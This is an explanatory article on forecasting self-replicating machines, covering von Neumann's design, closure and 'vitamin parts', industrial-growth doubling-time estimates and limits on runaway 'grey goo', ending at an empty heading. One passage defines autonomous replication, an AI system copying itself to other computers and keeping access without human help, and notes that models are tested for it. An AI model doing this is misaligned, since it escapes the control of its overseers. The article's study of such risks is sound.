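# Forecasting the long-run outcomes of self-replicating machines

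## What a self-replicating machine is, and what forecasts about it claim

A self-replicating machine builds working copies of itself, which can build further copies. The term covers computer programs, robot factories and devices too small to see. Programs that copy themselves have existed since the 1950s, and computer viruses are a familiar example. Nobody has built a physical machine that gathers its own raw materials and makes all its own parts from them. People have nonetheless been forecasting the results for nearly two centuries, because repeated copying can produce huge numbers of machines. Thirty doublings turn one machine into about a billion. Forecasters variously predict that these machines will end scarcity, settle the galaxy or wipe out humanity.

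A *replicator* is a machine or program that can make a working copy of itself, including the ability to copy again. If a robot assembles other robots but doesn't give them the program for assembling robots, copying stops after one extra generation. Taylor and Dorin (2020) point out in *Self-Reproducing Machines*, the first chapter of a history of the subject, that no system copies itself unaided, because copying always takes a suitable structure in a suitable environment. So the useful question about any replicator is how much its environment contributes to the copying.

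### Von Neumann's scheme

In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, the mathematician John von Neumann (1948) showed how a machine could build another machine no simpler than itself. People have long had the intuition that machines cannot reproduce, because a machine that builds another must contain a complete description of it, plus the equipment to carry out that description. The builder should therefore be more complicated than the machine it builds, and each generation should be simpler than the last, though living things plainly reproduce without this happening.

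He imagined a reservoir in which about a dozen kinds of elementary part float in large numbers. In it he placed a machine with three components:

- a constructor, A, which builds whatever machine a coded instruction describes;
- a copier, B, which duplicates any instruction without acting on it;
- a controller, C, which runs the other two in order.

A, B and the controller together are called D. D receives an instruction, I, which describes a machine. The controller first has A build that machine, then has B copy I. Finally, the controller inserts the copy into the new machine and releases that machine.

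So far this is only a very flexible factory. It becomes self-replicating when it is given an instruction that describes D itself, written I_D. The constructor then builds a new D, the copier makes a new I_D, and the controller joins them into a copy of the original, D + I_D.

The scheme requires the machine to use the description in two ways. The constructor follows it as instructions, and the copier duplicates its marks without interpreting them. If the constructor also had to build the offspring's description by following instructions, the description would have to contain a description of itself, which would contain another, without end. Von Neumann also showed that the argument is not circular, because D is complete before anyone writes I_D, and adding I_D does not change D. Cells use DNA in the same two ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it for daughter cells, and von Neumann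 compared the instruction to a gene.

With a small extension, the system can also make other machines, which matters a great deal for economic forecasts. If the instruction describes D plus some other machine F, such as a solar panel or a weapon, the system makes an F each time it reproduces itself.

Von Neumann removed a logical objection to replicators, but he did not show that anyone could build one out of rock and sunlight. His scheme leaves out most of the engineering problems. It assumes that the parts are already made and floating within reach. In *From Idea to Reality*, a later chapter of their history, Taylor and Dorin note that he did not deal with fuel or energy, and that his machine had no means of maintaining itself. Even his later version, a pattern on a grid of squares, needed roughly 200,000 squares for one machine and its instructions, and the first computer implementation,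 a simplified one, came out only in 1995.

### Closure, and why one missing part matters

A replicating system's *closure* is the share of its parts, energy and control that it can supply itself. In their book-length survey *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) treat these as separate requirements, which they call matter, energy and information closure. A fully closed system still takes in ore and sunlight, but it finds them locally and handles them without outside help.

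To copy itself, a system must be able to make every one of its parts. A 1980 NASA study of a lunar factory also required the system to make enough of each part, and to make them fast enough. If the system falls short on any of these, the fix is usually to add a machine, but the system must then make that machine's parts too.

Freitas and Merkle cite estimates from space manufacturing studies that 90 to 96% closure is attainable for particular, non-replicating uses. Engineers call the remaining 4 to 10% "vitamin parts", after the vitamin C that humans must eat because their bodies cannot make it. At 96% closure, a lunar project would have to ship 1/25 as much material from Earth as it would with no closure.

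For freight costs that is nearly as good as full closure. For growth it is a different matter. Let each machine have mass M and closure c, and let the outside world supply S kilograms of vitamin parts a year. The number of new machines per year can never exceed

S / ((1 − c) × M).

In an invented example, a ten-tonne machine can build one copy of itself a year, and four tonnes of vitamin parts are available each year. The example starts with one machine and assumes that nothing wears out and no unused parts are stored.

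| Closure | Most copies per year | Machines after 10 years | Machines after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 10 | 76 | 176 |
| 98% | 20 | 132 | 332 |
| 100% | no limit from imports | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |

At first all three populations double every year. Then the demand for vitamin parts exceeds the supply, and the first two grow by a fixed number of machines a year. Better closure makes this linear growth faster but doesn't make it exponential again. If the supply also grows, the replicators grow only as fast as the industry that makes the parts.

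Microchips are the usual example of a part that a self-replicating machine might not be able to make for itself, since it takes tons of equipment to produce a few ounces of them. Anyone who forecasts explosive growth therefore has to explain where the chips would come from.

Freitas and Merkle think full closure is plausible, and offer the factories of the United States as proof, since together they make everything that factories contain. To the objection that people run these factories, they reply that an economy which makes all of its own structure counts as self-replicating whoever controls it. That definition is fair, but it doesn't help a forecaster judge whether machines could keep replicating against human wishes. Freitas and Merkle also cite computer viruses as an example of replication without human control. Viruses do show that a program can direct its own copying, but directing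 a mine and a smelter is a much larger job.

A system is *self-sustaining* if it can obtain its own energy, materials, repairs or computing without human help. A replicator that depends on people for electricity may multiply quickly and still stop when they cut the power. A station that repairs itself for a thousand years is self-sustaining even if it never builds another station. Forecasts of rapid expansion depend mainly on replication and closure. Forecasts that the machines will last permanently, or that nobody will be able to switch them off, also require them to be self-sustaining.

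### Three kinds of replicator

Software replicators copy themselves within a computer or from one computer to another. They came first among self-replicating machines because their surroundings supply nearly everything they need, including chips, electricity, a network, and people to maain it all. In 1953 Nils Barricelli, a researcher visiting von Neumann's group in Princeton, ran patterns of numbers that reproduced and mutated in the memory of an early computer. *Autonomous replication* means an AI system copying itself to other computers and continuing to run there without human help. This requires more than a virus does, because the system must find machines powerful enough to run it and keep its access to them. Researchers now test AI models for the abilities involved.

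Factories and robots that build more of themselves have a harder task, because they need ore, energy, room to expand and, for now, imported electronics. In *The Next Evolution*, the closing chapter of their history, Taylor and Dorin add repair and waste removal, since broken machines would eventually clog the site. The replicator could be a group of thousands of specialised machines that together copy the whole group, even though none could copy itself alone.

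Microscopic replicators would assemble themselves from molecules, and would need a supply of the right molecules and a source of energy wherever they were. Their appeal is that they could work quickly. Freitas and Merkle estimate that a chip-making machine takes about 24 days to produce its own weight in chips. By comparison, a molecular arm that the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler designed on paper has about four million atoms and is meant to place a million atoms a second, so it would place its own mass in four seconds. That figure covers only the arm, not a controller or a plant for preparing its materials, so it is not a doubling time for a complete replicator. Still, the arm's speed explains why fears of runaway "grey goo" have centred on microscopic machines.

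The three differ in how much they rely on their surroundings. Taylor and Dorin describe a general trade-off in which a replicator that relies more on its environment can be simpler but can reproduce in fewer places.

### What early writers hoped and feared

The first known growth forecast dates from 1833. *An Afterword to Rise of the Self-Replicators* (Taylor, 2023) describes how the German inventor John Adolphus Etzler promised a life without work within ten years. Machines running on wind, waves and sunlight would make everything people needed, including more machines. In his financial calculations, Etzler assumed that the number of machines would grow tenfold every year. At that rate one machine becomes ten billion in a decade, so his forecast depended almost entirely on the assumed rate. In the 1840s his followers sent more than 200 people to found a settlement in Venezuela, where at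 least 23 of them died.

The fear that machines would replace humans arrived with the theory of evolution. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, Samuel Butler suggested that humans were creating their own successors. As Taylor and Dorin (2018) recount in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, Butler expected people to become something like domestic animals, treated kindly as long as machines needed them for feeding, repair and reproduction. In present-day terms, he thought humans would be protected by the machines' incomplete closure, meaning their inability to reproduce without outside help. He then raised the possibility that machines would come to reproduce by themselves.

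Butler kept changing his mind about machines. In 1865 he described them as extensions of the human body that would improve the species. In his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, he described them as parasites that lived off people's eagerness to build better ones, and he worried that human bodies would waste away. Around 1867 the economist Alfred Marshall sketched a learning machine that might make others like itself, with small variations, so that natural selection would operate. George Eliot discussed mass unemployment in 1879.

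Twentieth-century writers introduced many of the other ideas in the modern debate. In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), humanity depends on a vast machine that repairs itself, until the repair system breaks down. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), robots have risen against their makers but cannot manufacture more robots without a secret formula, which the last humans have. The formula acts as a vitamin part (something a replicator needs but cannot make) that the humans deliberately withhold. Taylor and Dorin found no other writer of the period who dealt seriously with controlling machine reproduction. In S. Fowler Wright's *Automata* (1929), machines design their own offspring, an idea now known as recursive self-improvement. In Philip K. Dick's *Second Variety* (1953), one side in a war builds self-manufacturing weapons, which then escape its control.

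People had equally large hopes for self-replicating machines. In 1929 the physicist J. D. Bernal proposed that people could live in hollow globes ten miles across. The globes would mine asteroids, build more globes and eventually leave the solar system as competition for sunlight grew.

By 1953, writers had published accounts of takeover, enfeeblement, job loss, abundance, cyborgs, arms races, self-improving machines and the settlement of space. The age of these ideas is not evidence for or against them. Taylor and Dorin also warn of a possible dystopian bias, because the writers were mostly young white men and stories need something to go wrong. No writer in their survey put odds on any of these outcomes.

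### Four claims in one

Forecasts about replicators often bundle together four claims that need different kinds of evidence.

Forecasts about self-replicating machines can make four kinds of claim. The first is that such machines are possible. Logic, physics and *exploratory engineering* all bear on this. Exploratory engineering means working out from known physics what a future technology could do, without predicting when anyone will build it. The second is when the machines will exist, which depends on money, engineering progress and whether anybody wants them. The third is what they will cause, which depends on growth rates, on closure (how much of itself a machine can make), and on how people and governments respond. The fourth is whether the result is good, which engineering cannot settle.

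In 2020, Taylor and Dorin saw no theoretical barrier to physical replicators. They thought success unlikely in the near term but expected significant progress over several decades. They listed both a transformed economy and threats to human survival among the possible effects, and said it was unclear whether the long-run outcome would be good or bad for humanity. A reader could agree that there is no theoretical barrier without accepting their views on timing, effects or the long-run outcome.

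The usual mistake is to treat strong evidence for one claim as evidence for the next. Von Neumann's proof supports the claim that self-replicating machines are possible, but it has no bearing on when they will be built. The fourth claim, that the outcome is good or bad, is the easiest to miss because forecasts often imply it while describing the third. In John W. Campbell's story *The Last Evolution* (1932), the last two humans console themselves that the machines will go on after them. A reader could agree with every event in that forecast and still consider it the worst possible ending.

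### The vocabulary of forecasting

A *probability forecast* gives the likelihood of an event as a number, such as a 10% chance of a self-replicating factory by 2060. A single forecast like this is hard to prove wrong, since unlikely events sometimes happen. But a forecaster can be tested on many forecasts, because about one in ten of the events that a good forecaster gives a 10% chance should happen.

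A *conditional forecast* gives the chance of one thing supposing that another happens. Conditional forecasts are well suited to keeping the four claims apart, because the chance that replicators cause a disaster by some date equals the chance that they exist by then, multiplied by the chance of disaster if they do. Suppose one forecaster gives a 40% chance that the machines will exist and a 5% chance of disaster if they do, while another gives 2.5% and 80%. Both put the overall chance of disaster at 2%, but they disagree about how likely the machines are, how dangerous they would be, and whether it would be wise to build one.

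Forecasters get a starting number from past cases. The cases they compare with the new one form a *reference class*, and the *base rate* is how often the event they are forecasting happened in that class. If 3 of 20 comparable projects met their deadlines, the base rate is 15%, and the forecaster then adjusts it for what is different about the new project.

Choosing a reference class for self-replicating machines is difficult. Taylor and Dorin compare evolvable physical replicators to invasive species, and think the machines might do far more damage because they would share no evolutionary history with life on Earth. Someone else might compare them to new factory equipment, which seldom seriously damages an ecosystem. Neither class contains a physical replicator of the kind being forecast, so two careful people can start from very different base rates.

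## How fast self-replicating industry could grow

If a population of machines doubles at a steady pace, its size after a time t is

N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/T)

N0 is the starting number and T is the *doubling time*, the time the population takes to double. Ten doublings multiply the population by 1,024, so a thousandfold increase takes about ten years if T is one year. According to Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), the most recent doubling of the world's robot population took six years. At that pace, a thousandfold increase would take about sixty years. People are poor at judging such growth by intuition. After 20 years, a population that doubles every year is about a million times its original size, while one that doubles every six years is about ten times its original size.

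Researchers have estimated T from factory designs, the return on existing machinery, government accounts of industry, past industrial booms and living organisms. Several of these estimates use the same ratio, the amount of equipment in a system divided by the amount it can make in a year. A 100-tonne factory that makes 100 tonnes of its own equipment a year can copy itself in a year. If every new part starts work immediately, growth compounds within the year and the doubling time falls to about 0.69 years (the natural logarithm of 2).

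### Factories designed on paper

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes a self-copying lunar factory that a NASA study group designed in the summer of 1980. A 100-tonne "seed" would land on the Moon and build a second factory within a year, using only sunlight, lunar soil and known ways of processing materials. The seed included 12 tonnes of paving robots, 4.4 tonnes of mining robots and 4 tonnes of robots for assembly and repair.

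NASA was interested in replication because the jobs it had in mind were so big. Freitas and Merkle describe a plan to make a million tonnes of solar cells on the Moon, a job that would take a single plant 6,000 years. If the plant and its copies first spent ten years replicating, doubling in number every year, the resulting 1,024 plants could finish the job in another six.

The one-year copying time was a target, however, and the group worked out what the machines would have to do to meet it. Freitas and Merkle explain that the group chose 100 tonnes partly because NASA could foresee launching that much. The design shows how productive the machines would need to be, but not whether anyone can build them.

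In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) modelled a lunar industry that starts smaller and cruder. The first set of machines weighs 7.7 tonnes and includes eight 3D printers. These printers have only poor alloys to work with, so the next generation must be 2.5 times as heavy to do the same job. Quality then improves, and by the sixth generation the industry makes all its own electronics. Each generation has two years to build the next.

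The speed of replication depends heavily on the speed of the printers. In the model, the eight printers each make 0.5 kg of parts an hour and have power 70% of the time, so together they make about 24.5 tonnes a year. At that rate they need roughly nine months to make a heavier replacement for the whole 7.7-tonne set. But commercial printers at the time made only 0.10 to 0.15 kg an hour, and Metzger and colleagues found that at those speeds a generation might need as long as ten years to produce the next.

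Small changes also compound. If the machines work at full speed, Earth launches 41 tonnes in total and the industry grows to as much as 40,000 tonnes, with up to 100,000 robots. At half speed, Earth launches 12 tonnes and the industry grows to 156 tonnes, with 60 robots. Halving the production rate cuts the final mass about 250-fold. Because the outcome is so sensitive, nobody can reliably estimate T from a design until someone has run the machines.

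### The return on machinery

Another way to estimate growth, which requires no design work, is to calculate how much new equipment existing equipment could make. *The Industrial Explosion*, written by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar for the research group Forethought, starts with US manufacturing. In 2022, US manufacturing produced about 48 cents of value for every dollar of buildings and machines it used. If all of that value took the form of new buildings and machines, the stock would double in about two years.

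An estimate of two years is too fast in some ways, because wages take about half the value and a complex factory often takes more than a year to build. It is too slow in others, because robots could work through the night and AI management might make factories two to four times as productive, according to Davidson and Hadshar, who settle on a year or less.

They check this against a humanoid robot that costs $100,000. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year, and they assume the robot does six times as much work because it works around the clock and faster than average. At that rate, the robot earns back its cost in five months. They lengthen this to between one and two years because the robot factories also have to be built, then shorten it to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of the robot's price.

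They call this a rough research note, and its estimates differ. The main text puts the first doublings at around a year, while one appendix ends with an estimate of "a few years".

Forethought expects three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers, for example through phones and sensors. This might raise output about tenfold, but only once, since people can only work so efficiently. The second stage is robot factories, and the one-year figure describes their early days. The third is nanotechnology, meaning very small machines that can build a wide range of things.

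Growth could also speed up, because production usually gets cheaper as producers make more. Davidson and Hadshar expect, based on other industries, that the number of robots will double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. Suppose the growth rate doubles after every three doublings in the number of robots, and the first three take a year each. The next three would take six months each, and the three after that would take three months each. If this pattern continued, any number of doublings would take less than six years in total.

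The number of robots cannot become infinite in year six, so something must stop the acceleration. Davidson and Hadshar extend the trend to 10^14 robots, the number they think 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power. At that point the doubling time is between a few days and less than a second, depending on the learning rate. This result is a good reason not to extend the trend that far.

### Input-output tables

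Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, has made the most detailed estimate, in his 2026 series *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He uses input-output tables, which are government accounts of what each industry buys from every other. According to Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Wassily Leontief, who invented the method, projected in 1945 how much steel the US would need in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points.

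Binder combines the tables with a growth model that also goes back to von Neumann. In an economy where every industry grows at the same rate g,

x = Ax + gBx

Here x lists each industry's yearly output. Matrix A records the goods each industry uses up per unit of output, such as the steel in a car. Matrix B records the buildings and equipment it must own per unit of output. So Ax is the output used up in production, and gBx is the output that goes into new capacity. Nothing remains for people to consume, which makes g the fastest growth rate the economy could sustain.

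With a single industry, the equation becomes 1 = a + gb, so

g = (1 − a)/b

Suppose making a dollar's worth of goods uses up 50 cents' worth (a = 0.5), and producing a dollar's worth every year takes 70 cents' worth of equipment (b = 0.7 years). Then the growth rate g is 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71 a year. The doubling time is 0.69/g, or just under a year.

If a fraction d of the equipment wears out each year, g falls to (1 − a)/b − d. With d at 10%, the doubling time rises to 1.1 years.

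Construction delays lower it too. If equipment takes L years to enter service, the economy has to commit resources now for the larger economy it will be by then. Ignoring wear, the growth rate becomes

g = ((1 − a)/b) × e^(−gL)

A six-month delay gives a doubling time of about 1.3 years, and a two-year delay gives one of almost two years. Because the growth rate g appears on both sides of the equation, a delay slows growth more in an economy that would otherwise grow faster.

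Binder's full model has 398 industries, uses 2017 US data and includes wear from the start. The table gives his doubling times in years, and each row includes the changes in the rows above it. "Around the clock" allows for normal maintenance.

| What the model includes | Factories run as they do now | Factories run around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 |
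| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Construction delays | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Some output goes to consumption | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Robots add little because they cost little compared with the value of their work. Binder assumes that a $30,000 robot body does $260,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in six weeks. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the 0.9 in the table rises to 1.5. A coarser version of the model gives similar answers for other rich countries, such as 1.8 years for Germany and 1.0 for France.

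Doubling every year is 100% annual growth, far above the 15% world growth whose probability forecasters have estimated. Binder argues that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen. That is mostly fair, but his own calculation assumes full automation and gives no reason to expect it. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), complained similarly that the work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives little indication of how likely it is.

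### The first years

The US economy could not start doubling every year as soon as robots could do all the work, because it produces too few capital goods. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, machinery is 17% of output, compared with 1.1% today, and construction is nearly 20%, compared with under 5%. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the transition while keeping consumption at or above today's level. If the economy reinvests half its output and new capacity takes six months to build, energy production takes 4.3 years to double the first time and 2.3 years the second.

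We can check these early years against past build-outs. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated how many robots the world makes and how fast that number is growing.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly production |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
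| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The humanoid figure is the least reliable, since production is growing from almost nothing and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Denain and Rivière looked at wartime production to see how a surge in demand could affect growth. US output of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the country mobilised for the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year once it had. In the most comparable cases, a shock raised the yearly growth multiple by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. With a similar shock today, output of robot arms, drones and wheeled robots would double every 10 to 16 months.

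They then suppose that demand for robots surges at the end of 2027. They think that by the end of 2030, factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible and think more than 15 million would take unusual luck. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest components are precision gears for the joints. If robot makers bought the world's entire current supply, they could build about 500,000 humanoids a year.

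Growing from 16,000 humanoids to between 5 and 10 million in five years requires doubling about every seven months, which is faster than Binder's whole economy. The forecast doesn't count robots building other robots. But a small industry can grow this fast by drawing steel, chips and workers from a much larger economy. Once robot-making is a large part of the economy, it can double only as fast as everything else does. Denain and Rivière's numbers are therefore good evidence about the first few years but poor evidence about T for a self-replicating system.

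Chips are the most disputed obstacle in this period. A commenter on the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that doubling the output of advanced chips every year could be the main bottleneck, perhaps by the fourth doubling if not the first. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital the economy needs, and that making the chip industry larger would compensate for its long lead times. He admitted that he had not looked into it in detail, and that a broader category in his data might hide the problem.

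Chips could limit growth despite their small share of cost if they turn out to be a vitamin part, meaning one the system can't make for itself. Binder's reply works only if spending more can speed up the production of chip-making equipment, and neither side gave figures for that.

Permits could slow growth further. Epoch AI's review *Explosive Growth from AI* lists regulation among the possible constraints. In Binder's model, a two-year wait for buildings lengthens the doubling time only from 0.9 to 1.4 years. An outright ban would slow growth far more, but Binder argues that every country would have to keep it, while any one of them could get rich by breaking it. He may be right, but that is a political judgement that input-output tables can't support.

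Some tasks may also still need people. Binder argues that if humans must do one task in twenty, workers from the other nineteen can move to that one, so production can grow twentyfold before workers run short. He expects machines to do the remaining tasks by then. But twentyfold growth is only a little over four doublings, and people can't always switch tasks. A former truck driver, for example, can't quickly replace a technician who calibrates chip-making machines.

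Other readers asked who would buy all this output. One reply was that factories can grow by supplying other factories, and that an arms race could absorb any amount of output. Binder expects competition to push countries and companies to reinvest. He calculates that the economy would still double every 20 months if they reinvested only half their output.

### The eventual maximum

A mature robot economy might grow faster than Binder's first estimate, since today's factories are designed around human workers and their wages. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* leaves out offices and other things that only people need, and uses cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. It also brings back some production methods from as early as 1947, which used more labour and less machinery. These changes reduce the estimated doubling time to between four and eight months. Binder assumes that permits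 take no time, and he is unsure how far engineers could cut the cost of equipment.

Living things copy themselves much faster. One strain of the duckweed *Wolffia microscopica* doubles in 29.3 hours, so it could grow a thousandfold in about 12 days. Fruit flies can double in days and rats in about six weeks, and Forethought uses these animals to suggest that robot doublings might eventually take days or weeks. These examples show that matter can copy itself this quickly, but they are weaker evidence about industry, because duckweed absorbs nutrients from the water it floats in and doesn't have to smelt metal.

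Wear is a minor objection to the higher speeds. Binder's main model assumes that machines age at the same rate however hard they work. If they instead wore out in proportion to use, the 85% annual growth rate with factories running around the clock would fall by about 2.5 percentage points.

Mining matters more, but still not very much. Copper is the most worrying of the bulk metals, since typical ore has fallen from about 2% copper in 1900 to 0.5% today. Binder estimates that copper mines would need 1.4 times as much equipment per tonne if the economy doubled in size, and 3.3 times as much if it grew tenfold. But mining is such a small part of the economy that costlier metals barely change the growth rate, and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. In a discussion of *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson argued more generally that raw materials had never held back growth before. This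 argument is less convincing, because past growth gave miners decades to open new mines.

Energy is the tightest limit. Binder calculates that oil could not support an economy five times today's size, and that burning enough coal instead would be disastrous for the climate. Running everything on solar power with four hours of battery storage, at projected 2030 costs, lengthens the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.5 years. A reader objected that four hours of storage is far too little, and Binder agreed.

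His longer answer, in the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, is a solar power system designed to reproduce quickly. The panel is a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, which robots roll out on the ground and staple down. It only has to last a year, since an economy that doubles every few months gets little benefit from a panel's later decades. The whole system, including batteries and 1,000 km of power line, takes 10.4 days to generate as much energy as was used to make it.

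If that were the only cost, the system could double in about a week. But the factories that make it take energy to build as well. Binder's limit on the growth rate, with g now measured per day, is

10.4g + 154g² = 1

The first term is the share of the system's energy that goes into making more panels, lines and batteries. The second is the share that goes into building their factories. The second term rises with the square of g because faster growth requires more factories and leaves less time over which to spread the energy used to build each one. Solving for g gives a doubling time of 13 days, and delays in construction and supply raise it to 16 days.

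The design still depends on unproven parts. The batteries need a catalyst that has lasted hundreds of hours in tests but would have to last a year. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out after a few doublings of world power, although Binder suggests taking iodine from seawater and designing panels without caesium.

Even if all of it worked, 16 days would be a limit for energy production, not a forecast for the whole economy. When Binder made energy free in his model of present-day industry, the doubling time fell only from about seven months to five and a half, because steel and machine tools became the bottleneck. He thinks mining and smelting could speed up a great deal, but he is less sure about vehicles, robots and chips, which have much longer supply chains and are harder to estimate from physics.

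## Whether runaway replicators could consume the Earth's living matter

In the "grey goo" forecast, microscopic replicators escape, feed on plants and animals, and turn them into more replicators until nothing is left alive. Unlike robot factories, which would grow on sites that people chose and for owners who wanted the output, these replicators would spread without anyone wanting them. Few forecasts about replicators have been checked as closely, and the man who first made this one later revised it.

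### Drexler's bottle

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler estimated how quickly a microscopic replicator could copy itself. He estimated that each robot arm would need about a million atoms and a simple computer about 100 million. With tape readers and chemical processors, the total came to less than 150 million atoms, which he raised to a billion to be safe. He assumed an arm could place a million atoms a second, roughly the rate at which a fast enzyme processes molecules. At that speed the machine would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, which is about as long as bacteria take in good conditions.

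Drexler imagined one such machine floating in a bottle of chemicals. If only the original made copies, there would be 36 of them after ten hours. But the copies make copies too, so ten hours is enough for 36 doublings:

2^36 = 68,719,476,736

That is about 69 billion machines. In less than a day they would weigh a ton, and in less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, "if the bottle of chemicals hadn't run dry long before".

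The machines would use up the chemicals in the bottle very early. A machine made of a billion carbon atoms would weigh about 2 × 10^-17 kg, so all 69 billion would weigh only 1.4 milligrams. If the bottle held a kilogram of usable chemicals, they would run out after about fifteen and a half hours. A bottle a thousand times bigger would last less than three hours longer.

In Drexler's calculation of replicators multiplying in a bottle of chemicals, the assumption about food supply fails first. The calculation also leaves out the problems of getting energy and reaching food, because the chemicals surround the machines and contain the energy they need. Outdoors, a replicator would have to find its food, digest it and carry its offspring to more. Drexler nevertheless warned later in the book that tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" could reduce the biosphere to dust within days. The bottle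 calculation can't support that warning because it doesn't cover how a machine would digest living matter such as a tree.

A replicator that could digest everything might also be slower. In *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials*, Szabo points out that bacteria copy themselves quickly partly because other organisms supply their food. He suggests that the simplest self-sufficient replicator may be the lichen, which grows slowly, and that more general replicators are probably slower. He doesn't estimate how much slower, but this is a good reason to doubt that an omnivorous machine would copy itself as fast as a well-fed bacterium.

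### Freitas's limits

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), Robert Freitas first considered what materials self-replicating machines could consume. Most designs for molecular machines use a lot of carbon. Living matter is about 23% carbon by weight and also works as fuel, while ordinary rock contains little carbon or energy. Freitas estimated the total mass of living things at 5 × 10^15 kg, which contains enough carbon for about 1.2 × 10^15 kg of machines.

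He then assumed a faster replicator than Drexler's. The smallest plausible one would have about 70 million atoms and might copy itself in 100 seconds. Going from one machine to 1.2 × 10^15 kg of them would take 109 doublings, or about three hours. If each part starts work before the rest of the machine is finished, the time falls to 7,600 seconds, just over two hours. Both times assume that every machine always has food within reach.

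Scarce elements could slow the machines down. The designs that Freitas examined contain a far higher proportion of sulphur than living things or rocks do, and waiting for enough of it could make copying up to 41 times slower, stretching a two-hour copying time to about three and a half days. This limit is weak, though, because a designer could probably choose materials that need less sulphur.

Travel time is a stronger limit on accidents. Machines this small can't fly much faster than the wind, about 10 metres a second, so from a single release site they would need about 30 days to spread around the Earth. With 100 evenly spaced sites they would need three days, and with a million sites only 40 minutes. A laboratory leak has only one release site, so someone would have to set up the additional sites deliberately.

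The most important limit is heat. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of machines gives off 100 megajoules (MJ), about five times the energy in a kilogram of wood. The Earth can lose this heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates more as it gets hotter. If the last doubling of the population gives off E joules, and the Earth's surface must stay at or below a temperature T, that doubling takes at least

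t = E / (2.8 × 10^7 × T^4 − 1.75 × 10^17) seconds

T is in kelvins. The first term in the brackets is the power the Earth radiates at that temperature, and the second is the power it receives from sunlight. The difference is the power the machines can add. Freitas's simple model leaves out greenhouse gases, so the Earth in it starts at about 8°C.

| Average surface temperature | Shortest time for the last doubling |
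|---|---|
| 12°C (4°C of warming) | 20 months |
| 27°C | 4 months |
| 47°C | 46 days |
| 100°C | 12 days |

Living things boil at 100°C, which would make them much harder to process. Heat therefore lengthens the last doubling from minutes to at least weeks, and to 20 months if the machines warm the planet by only 4°C. Freitas chose 4°C because he considered it close to the warming that climate scientists would notice immediately.

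These times are probably too long. They imply that the last doubling gives off about 5 × 10^23 joules, but Freitas calculates elsewhere in the paper that burning the whole biosphere would release only about 10^23 joules. Sunlight can't make up the difference, because the formula already counts its heat. With the smaller figure, 4°C of warming allows the last doubling to finish in about four months, which is still far more warning than two hours.

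More seriously, the limit depends on the machines being inefficient. Drexler had argued that molecular manufacturing might in theory give off as little as 0.1 MJ of heat per kilogram. At that efficiency, the machines could complete their last doubling in about 1,000 seconds without boiling the Earth's water. Freitas knew of no design that could do this, and thought machines able to digest many kinds of living matter would probably waste a lot of energy.

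Heat also does little to slow the early doublings. In one of his examples, machines that copy themselves every 100 seconds hit the heat limit when they weigh about 50 million tonnes, only 0.001% of all living matter. If they had already spread widely, they could reach that mass in under two hours. After that, the heat limit allows only a fixed mass of new machines each day, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, and the remaining 17 would take about seven months. That might be enough time to save most of the biosphere, but perhaps not the places where the machines started.

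Replicators face a trade-off between speed and stealth. Fast ones would give off heat that infrared satellites could detect. Ones slow enough to escape thermal monitoring would need many years to consume the Earth's living matter, during which people could find them by sampling soil, air and water. Plants would also be growing back, and Freitas estimated that the machines would have to consume between 0.4% and 10% of living matter a year to outpace regrowth.

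He concluded that vigilant monitoring could catch every scenario he examined early enough for a defence. His own "grey dust" scenario is a reason to qualify that conclusion. In it, the machines float in the air, run on sunlight and take their carbon from carbon dioxide. They would not need to consume living matter, but they could block out the Sun. If they started out evenly spread, they would dim sunlight by 1% after 1.85 days, which the instruments of 2000 could detect, and block it completely about three and a half hours later.

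More sensitive dust monitors might give an earlier warning. For the clean-up, Freitas proposed dropping 88 kg of defensive robots from each of a million sites. The robots would sweep the whole atmosphere with fine nets in about a day, but someone would have to build and store them beforehand, using technology as advanced as the attacker's. The replicating dust would be very hard to design, since it could contain almost nothing except carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen.

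In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, a review posted to a mailing list that May, the programmer Hal Finney (2000) raised several concerns about the paper but thanked its author for bringing hard numbers to a debate that had too often been about generalities. His praise seems fair, because the numbers made it possible to say which assumptions would have to change for the disaster to happen in hours.

### How expert opinion changed

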